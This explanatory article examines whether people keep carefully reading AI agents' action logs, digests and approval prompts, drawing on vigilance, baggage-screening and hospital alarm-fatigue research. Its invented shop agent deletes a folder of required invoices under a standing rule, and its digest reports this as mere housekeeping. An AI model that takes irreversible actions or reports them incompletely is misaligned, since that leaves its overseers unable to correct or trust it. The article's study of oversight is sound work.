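# Will people keep reading AI agents' activity logs once the logs look routine?

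## What an agent log is and what reviewing it requires

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. It chooses each step based on the one before. A person can watch this, but many agents now work for hours, and some start on a schedule when nobody is there. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gathered the records of 25,014 automated agent workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and found about 2.45 million runs in 90 days of summer 2026. One of these workflows reads the comments that human reviewers leave on code and each week proposes new standing instructions for the project's coding assistant. In August it examined 49 code changes, and a maintainer later refined and accepted its proposals.

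Somebody stays responsible for what such an agent does. Usually that person checks a record afterwards or answers the agent's requests for permission as they arrive. Agents mostly do what they should, so the person mostly reads about things that went fine. Psychologists and engineers have long asked whether people keep checking carefully under those conditions, studying radar operators, nurses and baggage screeners, and there is now some evidence about AI agents too. The answer depends on what the person is shown and on what "checking" means.

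### The action log, the digest and the approval prompt

An action log is the surrounding software's record of each step an agent took. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such logs as semi-structured, because the times, tool names and links between steps follow a fixed format, while the questions, retrieved text and model messages are free text. A digest is a periodic summary of the agent's activity for a person to read, often written by the agent itself. An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses one action. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the software halts the action, shows the reviewer some context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI promises a request for approval before "actions of consequence".

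Take an invented agent that checks payments overnight for a small online shop. Its action log for one night might include these entries, among several hundred others:

| Time | Step | Detail | Result | Who or what allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00:04 | Read file | refund-policy.md | Success | Standing rule |
| 02:00:09 | Query database | Orders and payments, last 24 hours | 1,310 rows | Standing rule |
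| 02:03:41 | Run command | Compare orders with payments | 1 mismatch | Standing rule |
| 02:04:10 | Send message | Customer of order 20817: "Your refund is on its way" | Success | Standing rule |
| 02:04:12 | Issue refund | Order 20817, €48.00 | Waiting, then success | Owner, at 08:41 |
| 02:05:30 | Delete folder | exports/old, 212 files | Success | Standing rule |

The digest that the owner finds at breakfast is shorter:

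> I compared 1,310 orders with payments and found one double charge (order 20817). I wrote to the customer. A refund of €48.00 needs your approval. I cleared out old export files.

The approval prompt is shorter still:

> Refund €48.00 to the card used for order 20817? Reason: double charge. Allow / Refuse

Now suppose that the folder held invoices which the shop must keep for the tax office. Nothing in the approval prompt bears on that. The digest has a line about it that looks like housekeeping. The folder's name and the number of files appear only in the action log, and even there the owner has to remember what the folder was for. (What agents leave out of their own summaries is a subject in itself.)

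Real logs can hold less than this one. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the guide for its coding agent Claude Code, an exported log event gives the time, the tool, whether it succeeded, how long it took and the source of the permission. The event omits the command unless an administrator chooses to include it. With the default settings, the deletion above could appear as another successful shell command. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the events from Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, record whether the user approved each action, rejected it or had already permitted it, but Cowork exports no events until an administrator sets a destination for them.

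### Five things that "a human reviews the log" can mean

The phrase covers at least five claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

1. A record exists. GitHub deletes the logs of public workflows after at most 90 days, and Khelifi and colleagues obtained log files for only about 23% of the runs in their 90-day window. Much of the gap looks innocent, since most of the empty archives they examined came from runs that had skipped every job. Even a complete-looking, signed log proves limited things. As Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out, a valid signature shows who produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that every relevant fact went in, or that the facts are true.

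2. Someone opened it. Access records can settle this, if anyone keeps them. A name in a form cannot. In the record format that Kainan and Hershman propose at the software company JFrog, the field for human reviewers is optional, and in their worked example the reviewer is also the owner of the work.

3. Someone read it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large company. They rarely followed action logs while an agent worked, and when they did, one spoke of "eyeballing" them. Another developer in the same group read and approved every line of code that an agent had written, so the habit depends on what is up for review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests a direct test of reading: pick some finished jobs and ask the reviewers to reconstruct what happened,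 why, and where they could have stepped in.

4. The reader would have noticed a problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent whose interface showed its steps, summaries and screenshots. One of them ordered food, read in the log that three items had gone into the cart, and believed it. The cart held two. On a task about the price of aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. A redesigned display helped a later group of 12 find errors faster, but their accuracy barely moved, and those who missed an error felt surer that the agent was right.

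5. The reader would have acted in time. In the shop, the message promising a refund went out more than six hours before the owner saw the request to approve one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it notification, not control, when an agent asks after it has done something irreversible. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, make the same point about people: a mere observer, with no means to change the outcome, does not mitigate any risk.

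Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, drawing on the psychology of monitoring. They ask whether the information is available, whether the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly, whether the overseer can act, and whether any feasible action remains. The early conditions take much less effort to document than the later ones, which partly explains why organisations offer them as proof. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the same trade-off for regulators, who can use simple checklists that may prove little or experiments that take a lot of resources.

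### Measuring whether a reviewer notices

Noticing is the part of the chain that experimenters know how to measure. They borrow from signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people overseeing AI. Each line that a reviewer judges ends up in one of four cells:

| | The line is a real problem | The line is harmless |
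|---|---|---|
| Reviewer says "bad" | Hit | False alarm |
| Reviewer says "fine" | Miss | Correct pass |

The hit rate is the share of real problems that the reviewer catches, or hits divided by hits plus misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless lines that the reviewer wrongly flags. Prevalence is the share of all lines that contain a real problem, which depends on the agent, not the reviewer.

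A hit rate alone is a poor measure of skill, because anyone can reach 100% by calling every line bad. The theory therefore separates two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells bad lines from good ones. The criterion is how readily the reviewer says "bad", or, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) puts it in a study of language models acting as overseers, how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate, the usual formulas are:

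sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 5% becomes −1.64. A higher *c* means the reviewer is more reluctant to flag a problem.

A reviewer who catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless lines has the same sensitivity, about 2.9, as one who catches 68% and wrongly flags 0.7%. They differ only in the criterion, which is 0.2 for the first and 1.0 for the second. If a reviewer shifted from the first pattern to the second, a manager who saw the hit rate drop from 90% to 68% might order more training, even though the reviewer could still tell bad lines from good ones as well as before and had only become less willing to flag lines.

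### Two hundred lines a day

Reviewing a log is harder when real problems are rare. Suppose a daily digest has 200 lines and one line in 5,000 is a real problem, so a problem appears about every 25 days. To help the reviewer, the company adds software that flags 90% of real problems and 5% of harmless lines. The software then flags about 10 harmless lines a day, or about 250 for every real problem that occurs.

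Over 25 days the reviewer receives 5,000 lines. The highlighter flags, on average, 0.9 real problems and 250 harmless lines, so roughly one flag in 280 is real. The reviewer gets ten flags a day and a real one about every four weeks. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.018%. A reviewer who reads only the flagged lines misses one problem in ten, even if they judge every flagged line correctly.

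Axelsson's 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a hypothetical small network with a million log records and two break-in attempts a day. If a detector caught every attempt and had a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% would be. Axelsson expected that security officers facing such odds would learn to ignore every alarm, including the real ones. This was a conjecture, since nobody had yet tested it experimentally in computer security.

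Some reluctance to object is rational, though. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the best threshold for objecting as the ratio of harmless to bad items, multiplied by the ratio of the stakes on a harmless item to those on a bad one. If one line in 5,000 is bad and the stakes are equal, a reviewer should object only when the evidence is about 5,000 times more likely to come from a bad line than from a harmless one. If the stakes on a bad line are 1,000 times as high, the figure drops to about five. Reading habits that are sensible for a shop's export files can therefore be reckless when the log covers its bank account.

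The rarity of real problems also makes it hard to measure how well reviewers catch them. In 90 days the digest contains three or four. A reviewer who caught three out of three looks perfect and one who caught two out of three looks mediocre, though their results differ by a single line. The correction that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends for small counts changes these scores to 88% and 63%, which are lower but hardly more precise. A problem that everyone missed may also never be discovered, and so never be counted. An organisation that wants to know its reviewers' hit rate within a reasonable time has to use planted test items, which are known problems inserted among the real lines.

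### Why checking might decline

A reviewer might spend twenty minutes a day on the digest in March and four in June. The drop has at least five possible explanations, and they require different remedies.

The reviewer may tire within each session. People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The reviewer should therefore miss more in the last lines of the digest than in the first, and a break should help. Sterz and colleagues treat this as a limit on what an employer can ask. They argue that if a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the person lacks the self-control that oversight requires, however good their intentions.

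Reviewers may also miss problems because of the prevalence effect, which makes people more likely to miss a problem when real problems are rare. The effect doesn't depend on how long someone has been watching, so it would appear in a reviewer's first five minutes, and rest would not fix it.

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something because they have seen it, or something much like it, many times. It happens across days as well as within a day. If habituation is why reviewers pay less attention to a log, an unfamiliar kind of line should still get their attention. Alarm fatigue is a slow or missing response to alarms after many that needed no action. It probably combines habituation with a correct belief that most alarms are false.

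A more mundane possibility is workload: reviewers may have too many lines to read or too many other duties. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that review gets worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that agents produce material faster than users can meaningfully review it. If workload is the cause, review quality should drop on busy days and recover on quiet ones.

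Finally, the agent may have improved, in which case the reviewer is right to spend less time on it. This justified trust is hard to tell from automation complacency, the reduced checking of a system that has been reliable so far, because in both cases the reviewer looks less when little has gone wrong. Whether less checking is justified depends on the agent's true rate of problems and the harm that missing one would do, neither of which can be learned from the reviewer's behaviour.

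So the drop from twenty minutes to four fits all five explanations. Counting the problems the reviewer catches doesn't show which explanation is right, because that count is the product of the number of lines, the prevalence and the hit rate. If the reviewer sees 6,000 lines a month, one in 1,000 is bad, and the hit rate is 80%, the reviewer catches about five problems a month. If the catches fall by half, the agent may be making half as many mistakes, or the reviewer may be missing 60% of them instead of 20%. Approval rates are ambiguous too. A near-perfect rate, of the kind seen with coding agents, could result from an agent that seldom asks for anything wrong or from rubber-stamping, which is approval without an examination that could have led to refusal.

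Telling these apart takes at least two independent measurements. Planted test items measure the hit rate, and a careful second review of a random sample of lines measures the prevalence. The timing of each miss and the day's workload help narrow down the cause. However, planting one item a day in a 200-line digest raises the prevalence from one in 5,000 to about one in 190. If reviewers miss items because they are rare, they will catch a larger share during the test than in their normal work.

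## Radar operators and baggage screeners: looking for signals that rarely come

Psychologists began to study how people watch for rare signals because British radar operators were missing German submarines during the Second World War. The operators flew patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the small blips that indicated a submarine. They had extensive training and obvious reasons to do well, but according to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they missed more and more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

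### The clock test

Mackworth reduced radar work to a simple task. *Vigilance* (Judi See, 2014) describes a blank clock face with a black pointer that moved 0.3 inches every second, but occasionally moved 0.6 inches instead. The subject sat alone for two hours and had to press a key at every double jump. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) reports 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or about one jump in a hundred.

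Mackworth's results, published in 1948, showed that detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly until the end of the session. Broadbent (1957) reports the same early drop on a simulated radar screen and in a listening task, where people had to notice an occasional longer tone. Air Force records of submarine sightings, sorted by how long the operator had been on watch, showed a similar drop, so the effect was not limited to laboratory volunteers.

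The decline in detection during a watch is easy to exaggerate, though. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted 37 experiments on simple visual signals and found an average loss of about 10 percentage points. Half of the loss came within 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. The experiments differed much more in the share of signals people detected at the start, which ranged from under 40% to over 90%. Teichner also strongly criticized the data. Few experimenters had properly measured how well people could see the signal before the watch began, and many reported results in blocks of up to half an hour, which hides the steepest part of the decline.

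Mackworth and others then tried to stop the decline, on the clock test and on close relatives of it. Broadbent describes these attempts:

| Change to the task | Effect on detection |
|---|---|
| Two people taking alternate half-hours | Roughly constant |
| A telephone call after an hour, asking for a better effort | Full recovery, gone after another half-hour |
| A message after each signal saying whether the subject had caught it | No decline in two hours |
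| Benzedrine, a stimulant | No decline |
| The experimenter staying in the room | Much better |
| An instruction to be especially alert at certain moments | No effect |
| A second key to press for every ordinary jump | The usual decline |

In the experiment in the bottom row, run by Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews in 1956, subjects had to respond once a second, to ordinary jumps as well as double ones. Their detection declined even though they were busy the whole time. A company that makes a reviewer click "Allow" on each harmless action therefore can't assume that the clicking keeps the reviewer alert.

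Telling people how they are doing has held up better. In a 2026 experiment, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people did an 18-minute watching task with or without regular reports on their performance. Sensitivity fell by 0.40 standard deviations with feedback and 1.09 without it. Feedback is hard to give in log review because somebody has to know the right answers first, and with real log lines usually nobody does.

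### What falls during a watch

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether the vigilance decrement reflects lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity.

By 1977, the evidence favored a shift in criterion over a loss of sensitivity, according to Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025). That year, Swets reviewed some 30 further applications of the theory and found that watchers consistently became stricter about what they reported as a signal, while sensitivity often held steady and fell by around 20% when it fell at all. Two years later, Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity would fall only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory rather than one in front of them, such as when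 noticing that a tone is slightly louder than usual.

In 1995 See and colleagues challenged this account with a meta-analysis of 42 studies, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the variability in the scores. The average was 0.71, and the great majority of conditions showed some decline, including slow tasks and tasks with the standard in plain view. See and colleagues concluded that real losses of sensitivity were much more common than people had thought.

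A later objection was that when people on watch make very few false alarms, a stricter criterion for reporting a signal can look like lost sensitivity. *Beyond detection rate* explains that a stricter criterion should lower both hits and false alarms, but if false alarms are already close to zero, they have no room to fall, so the data show only the drop in hits.

For example, suppose a reviewer's hit rate on the 200-line digest falls from 90% to 70%, with no false alarms among 200 harmless lines either time. *d′* can't be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, so an analyst might count half a false alarm, or 0.25%, each time. Measured sensitivity then drops from 4.1 to 3.3. But the reviewer's true sensitivity could have stayed at 4.1 if a stricter criterion for flagging lines had also cut the true false-alarm rate from 0.25% to 0.018%. The expected number of false alarms in 200 lines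 would then be 0.5 before and 0.04 after, so the analyst would most likely see none both times and wrongly report a loss of sensitivity.

Thomson and colleagues tested their objection by showing people a stream of words and asking them to respond whenever one named a four-legged animal. For one group, the stream also contained equal numbers of targets and lures, which named animals without four legs. The lures drew enough false alarms to measure. Sensitivity appeared to fall when the researchers counted every response, but when they counted only responses to targets and lures, sensitivity held steady and only the criterion shifted. Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the theory and the method. They also said that Thomson and colleagues had passed over large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them on that point.

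Jerison and Pickett raised a third possibility in 1963, that people may not be attending at all for some stretches of the watch. A daydreaming person produces no hits and no false alarms, which in the usual analysis looks like a stricter criterion combined with poorer sensitivity. Later researchers added a term for such lapses to their statistical models, and in one analysis they found all three changes at once. When others applied the method to a large existing data set, they found evidence of lapses in place of the apparent loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think it would be a mistake to dismiss sensitivity losses altogether, but they want the older comparisons redone with methods that don't produce spurious ones.

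Shorter sessions should help reviewers who miss a line because their attention lapses, but may do little for reviewers whose criterion for flagging a line has drifted, since they may have noticed something odd and let it go.

One explanation for the drift in the criterion is that people learn how rare the signals are. Practice periods usually contain far more signals than the watch itself, as Teichner notes, so people begin by expecting too many. They then adjust until they report a signal about as often as one occurs. Klein and Feltmate cite a reanalysis of 30 published experiments that strongly supports this account. Learning can't fully explain the drift, because a half-hour break restored performance on the clock test, and people don't forget in half an hour how rare something is. But someone who has read an agent's digest every morning for three months has had plenty of time to learn,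 and may open today's digest with the criterion already set high.

### Watching automation that works

Mackworth's subjects watched for the signal themselves, whereas the reader of an agent's log checks work the agent has already done, nearly always correctly. In the laboratory experiment closest to that situation, published in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to fly a simple simulated aircraft. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They were also supposed to catch any fault the system missed.

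For some participants, the system caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. Participants with the alternating system detected 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% for those with a constant system. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

The constant systems, taken together, were as reliable on average as the alternating one, so average reliability can't explain the difference. People seem to have kept checking because the alternating system visibly got worse from time to time. People reading an agent's logs get no such reminder if the agent performs equally well every day.

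In a second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task, and people caught nearly all the faults the automation missed, whether its reliability was constant or not. Complacency in this study therefore appeared only when people had other work to do. That fits the shop owner, who reads the digest over breakfast with a day's business waiting, better than it fits an employee who only reviews logs. It is less clear whether the 33% reflects carelessness, because someone with two other jobs may sensibly spend less time on the one a machine is already doing.

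The experiment's numbers don't apply to the digest. Even the better constant system missed one fault in eight, so participants had regular chances to see it fail. With one bad line in 5,000, a reader of the digest may go weeks without such a chance. That is unlikely to make people check more, but the experiment doesn't show how much less they would check.

### Rare threats in baggage

Most of these experiments used signals that vanished within seconds, whereas an X-ray image of a suitcase stays on the screen until the screener moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that it was therefore an open question whether rarity would also cause misses in images that stay visible. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the prevalence of targets well below 1% in both airport baggage and cancer screening.

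In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested how rarity affects search using artificial baggage images. Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping, half-transparent objects on a noisy background. When half of the images contained a tool, they missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when 10% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that others have found the same effect with much simpler images, such as a letter T hidden among Ls.

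Part of the explanation is again a stricter criterion. When threats are rare, searchers report fewer of them, make fewer false alarms and answer more quickly that nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking research in which people looking for rare targets also fixated fewer objects in each image. So searchers miss some threats after looking at them, and miss others because they stop before reaching them. A more trivial cause in some experiments was that people got into the rhythm of pressing "absent" and pressed it before they could stop themselves.

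Trained staff also miss rare signals. In a study published in 2013, Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained American checkpoint screeners as part of the screeners' final evaluation. They worked through five blocks of simulated bags. In the first three, at most 5% of the bags held a threat and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags held a threat and the screeners got feedback on every answer. In the fifth, threats were rare again. Screeners detected more threats in the fourth block than in the first three, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. Because everyone did the blocks in the same order, practice could account for part of that gain. The screeners had also become more willing to call a bag dangerous, consistent with a shift in criterion.

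That burst of common threats was one of the few remedies to have worked in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven that Wolfe and colleagues had tried earlier. Having two people search together, forcing searchers to slow down, mixing in other targets that appeared often, and putting several targets in one image all failed to raise the detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, raised it, and they also raised false alarms.

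At an airport, each false alarm delays a passenger and requires a hand search. Accepting more false alarms to catch more real problems may make more sense in log review, where a reader can often settle a doubtful line by opening one file. If so, a remedy that makes reviewers more suspicious could still be useful, even if they get no better at telling real problems from harmless lines.

Money can help a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, but prevalence still influenced their search more than reward did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect particularly stubborn in its summary of past attempts to remedy it.

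### Threat image projection

Real bombs are too rare to show how good airport screeners are at finding them, so many airports use threat image projection. Software takes a picture of a weapon or explosive from a library and inserts it into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then gets a message that the threat was fictional or, if they cleared the bag, that they missed it. The software stores each result, and over months the airport collects enough of them to calculate a hit rate for each screener and for each kind of threat.

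This is the best-established form of planted test item. It measures the hit rate during normal work, with real queues and real tiredness. It also provides the feedback that helped Mackworth's subjects, because the software stores the right answer for every item it plants.

Planting fake threats also raises the prevalence that screeners experience. If the software adds one to every 50th bag, prevalence is at least 2% however rare real weapons are, which may keep screeners more alert. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in vigilance experiments, people who first trained with frequent signals did better even after the signals became rare. But 2% is still low. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's volunteers missed targets more than twice as often at 10% prevalence as at 50%. To bring a daily 200-line digest up to 10%, a company would have to add about 22 fake lines, and the reader would spend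 much of the morning on them.

Planting cases is not necessarily better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted cases, which it calls catch trials, against having two people screen each image, and found that the catch trials gave no better sensitivity.

The method has several weaknesses as a measurement. It covers only the threats that someone thought to put in the library. If the inserted pictures look slightly artificial, screeners may learn to spot the insertion instead of the weapon, and their scores will overstate how well they detect real weapons. The airport also has to count the harmless bags that each screener flags, because planted threats measure only the hit rate. And if the airport switches the software off, the hit rate may fall, and the software won't be running to detect the drop.

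All of these problems would carry over to an agent's log. A planted line would record something the agent never did, such as exporting customer data to an unfamiliar address. The reviewer would have to learn that the line was planted as soon as they responded, before anyone acted on it. If a company planted only exports, it would learn how well its reviewers catch exports, but not other harmful actions.

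Hit rates are also imprecise when they are based on few planted items. Suppose a reviewer finds 14 of 20. The measured hit rate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the reviewer might be missing anywhere from one in seven problems to half of them. If the reviewer finds 140 of 200, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%, but planting 200 items at one a day takes more than six months.

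Changes over time are even harder to establish. If a reviewer has a steady hit rate of 80%, their scores on two sets of 20 items will differ by four or more about one time in six. A manager who saw the same reviewer find 18 of 20 in March and 14 of 20 in June would probably see a decline, but the drop could be chance. Pooling results across a team gives a firmer answer sooner, though only about the team. If a company ranks individual reviewers on 20 items each, the ranking will mostly reflect luck.

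### From X-ray images to log lines

It is unclear how much of this applies to someone reading an agent's log, because watching a radar screen is a continuous perceptual task, while a digest is a short text that the reader can open at any time.

Those differences matter most for the vigilance decrement. In an experiment Broadbent describes, Fraser showed people a series of circles and asked them to report any of unusual size. Detection declined over the session when each circle stayed for one second, but not when it stayed for more than two. Broadbent himself had people watch twenty dials on which a dangerous reading remained until somebody acted, and they responded as quickly at the end as at the beginning. Detection of Mackworth's radar echoes did decline even though each echo lasted four seconds, perhaps because the echoes could appear anywhere on the screen and people had to search for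 them. A digest also has to be searched, but its lines stay put for as long as the reader likes, and the reader can take breaks.

The classic decrement therefore probably explains little of what goes wrong when someone spends ten minutes reading a digest. It is more relevant to someone who watches an agent's actions scroll past for an hour. There is little direct evidence for either case. Of the 138 conditions in the 1995 meta-analysis, only four combined a slow pace with letters, digits or other symbols. One showed no loss of sensitivity, and the other three averaged 0.78, slightly above the overall figure. Reading words does not in itself protect people, since Thomson and colleagues' subjects read words and their criterion still shifted.

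The prevalence effect is more likely to carry over to activity logs, because it occurs even when images stay on the screen for as long as the searcher wants. It also leads people to stop searching early, which is even easier for the shop owner reading a digest, who doesn't have to judge each line, than for a baggage screener, who has to clear or flag every bag. However, the lowest prevalence that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested was 1%, which is 50 times as high as one line in 5,000. Below 1%, the miss rate might keep rising or level off.

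People reviewing a log can also read a line carefully and still not recognise the problem. The shop owner could give the digest's line about old export files full attention and not realise that the invoices were lost. Experiments on vigilance and prevalence leave out this difficulty because they measure how often people overlook something they would recognise if they looked at it properly. Mackworth's subjects knew what a double jump looked like, and a screener knows what a gun looks like. For log lines that look harmless without outside knowledge, the hit rate could be much worse than those experiments suggest, and neither rest nor higher prevalence would improve it.

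A company could vary how often it plants test items in the log to learn whether reviewers miss them because they are rare (the prevalence effect) or because reviewers do not understand them. If reviewers catch a larger share in weeks with ten planted items a day than in weeks with one a day, rarity is part of the cause. If they miss the same kind of item however common it is, they probably do not know what it means, and the log line needs more context.

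## Hospital monitor alarms

Monitors on a hospital ward alert nurses to possible problems, whereas radar operators and baggage screeners have to find the signal themselves. The nurse decides whether to respond to each alarm, and nearly all the alarms need no action. Someone who gets warnings from software that checks an agent's log is in a similar position. Researchers have filmed how nurses respond to the alarms.

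### How a monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor measures heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and compares each reading with an upper and a lower limit. When a reading stays outside its limits for a few seconds, the monitor beeps or displays a message. The standard settings in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco set off an alarm when a patient's heart rate was below 50 or above 130 beats a minute (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*). Other alarms report abnormal heart rhythms or technical faults such as a loose electrode.

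Each alarm limit makes sense by itself. Hospitals accept many false alarms to avoid missing one cardiac arrest, because a miss can kill the patient and an unnecessary alarm takes only a moment of a nurse's time. But a monitor checks many limits every minute of the day, and emergencies are rare, so most alarms are unnecessary.

Standard limits also don't reflect what is normal for a particular patient. One of the San Francisco patients had a persistently irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the limit. Nobody had adjusted the settings, and over six days the monitor raised 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm.

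Some alarms are still in use after the reason for them has gone. In the 1960s doctors believed that certain extra heartbeats led to lethal rhythms, so manufacturers built alarms to detect them. A trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on drugs for the extra beats than on a placebo, and the beats have not required action since. In March 2013 the San Francisco monitors still reported them 854,901 times, though mostly as silent messages.

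### False alarms and true alarms that need no action

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in the five units for 31 days. Monitors for the 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists compared 12,671 alarms of six heart-rhythm types with the patients' other recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. A false alarm can occur when a patient brushes their teeth, for example, because this can produce a trace that looks like a lethal heart rhythm.

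That percentage is based on only about 0.5% of the study's alarms. One patient, whose heartbeat registered weakly on most electrodes, accounted for 45% of the alarms examined. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still be false. The percentage is the share of alarms that were false, which is different from the false-alarm rate used for log reviewers.

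Even a true alarm may need no action. The monitors correctly detected 168 runs of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those of one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), kept the two problems apart. They called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's state. A valid alarm was actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. At a children's hospital in Philadelphia, the alarms about patients' conditions divided as follows:

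| | Intensive care (1,014 alarms) | General ward (1,431 alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| False | 24% | 61% |
| True but nonactionable | 63% | 38% |
| Actionable | 13% | 1% |

Better sensors would remove false alarms, but in this intensive-care unit, even with perfect sensors, five of every six alarms would still have needed no action from a nurse. Only changing the alarm limits or using fewer kinds of alarm would remove those.

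Published percentages often blur this distinction. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of Taiwanese nurses, cites one study in which 15% of alarms were false, another in which 44% were, and a range of 85–99% for alarms that needed no intervention. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) combines the two categories, giving 80–99% for alarms that are "false or clinically insignificant".

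Warnings about an agent can also be false or nonactionable. A warning that the shop's agent deleted 212 files is false if the agent didn't delete them, and nonactionable if the files were spare copies. Better detection software can fix false warnings, but fixing nonactionable ones requires someone who knows what the files were for.

### What nurses do when an alarm sounds

In 2010 the press reported that a patient had died at a prestigious American medical center after several low-heart-rate alarms. According to Drew and colleagues, nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. One death can't show how nurses usually respond to alarms, so researchers have used video to study this.

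Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They compared these response times with the number of nonactionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 95% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 95% answered within |
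|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 25.1 min | 9.8 min | 28.9 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 26.0 min | 11.6 min | 63.2 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 33.1 min | 8.3 min | 69.5 min |

In intensive care the median response time rose tenfold, although the busiest group contained only 27 alarms. On the ward the median hardly changed, and the difference was in the slowest responses. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. Nurses may also have had good reasons to be slow, since a nurse who has checked the same loose sensor five times may sensibly finish another task first.

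The same group published a larger study in 2017, with 38 nurses, 100 patients and 551 hours of video. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about one in 235. This time the researchers had enough data to adjust for several factors at once, and recent exposure to nonactionable alarms did not affect response time. Other things did:

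| Faster responses | Slower responses |
|---|---|
| Lethal heart-rhythm alarm: 1.2 min | Any other alarm: 10.4 min |
| Nurse with one patient: 3.5 min | Nurse with more than two: 10.6 min |
| Nurse in first year of work: 4.4 min | Nurse with a year or more: 8.8 min |
| Patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention: 5.5 min | They had not: 10.7 min |
| No family in the room: 6.3 min | Family present: 11.7 min |

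Responses also slowed a little with each hour of the shift, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

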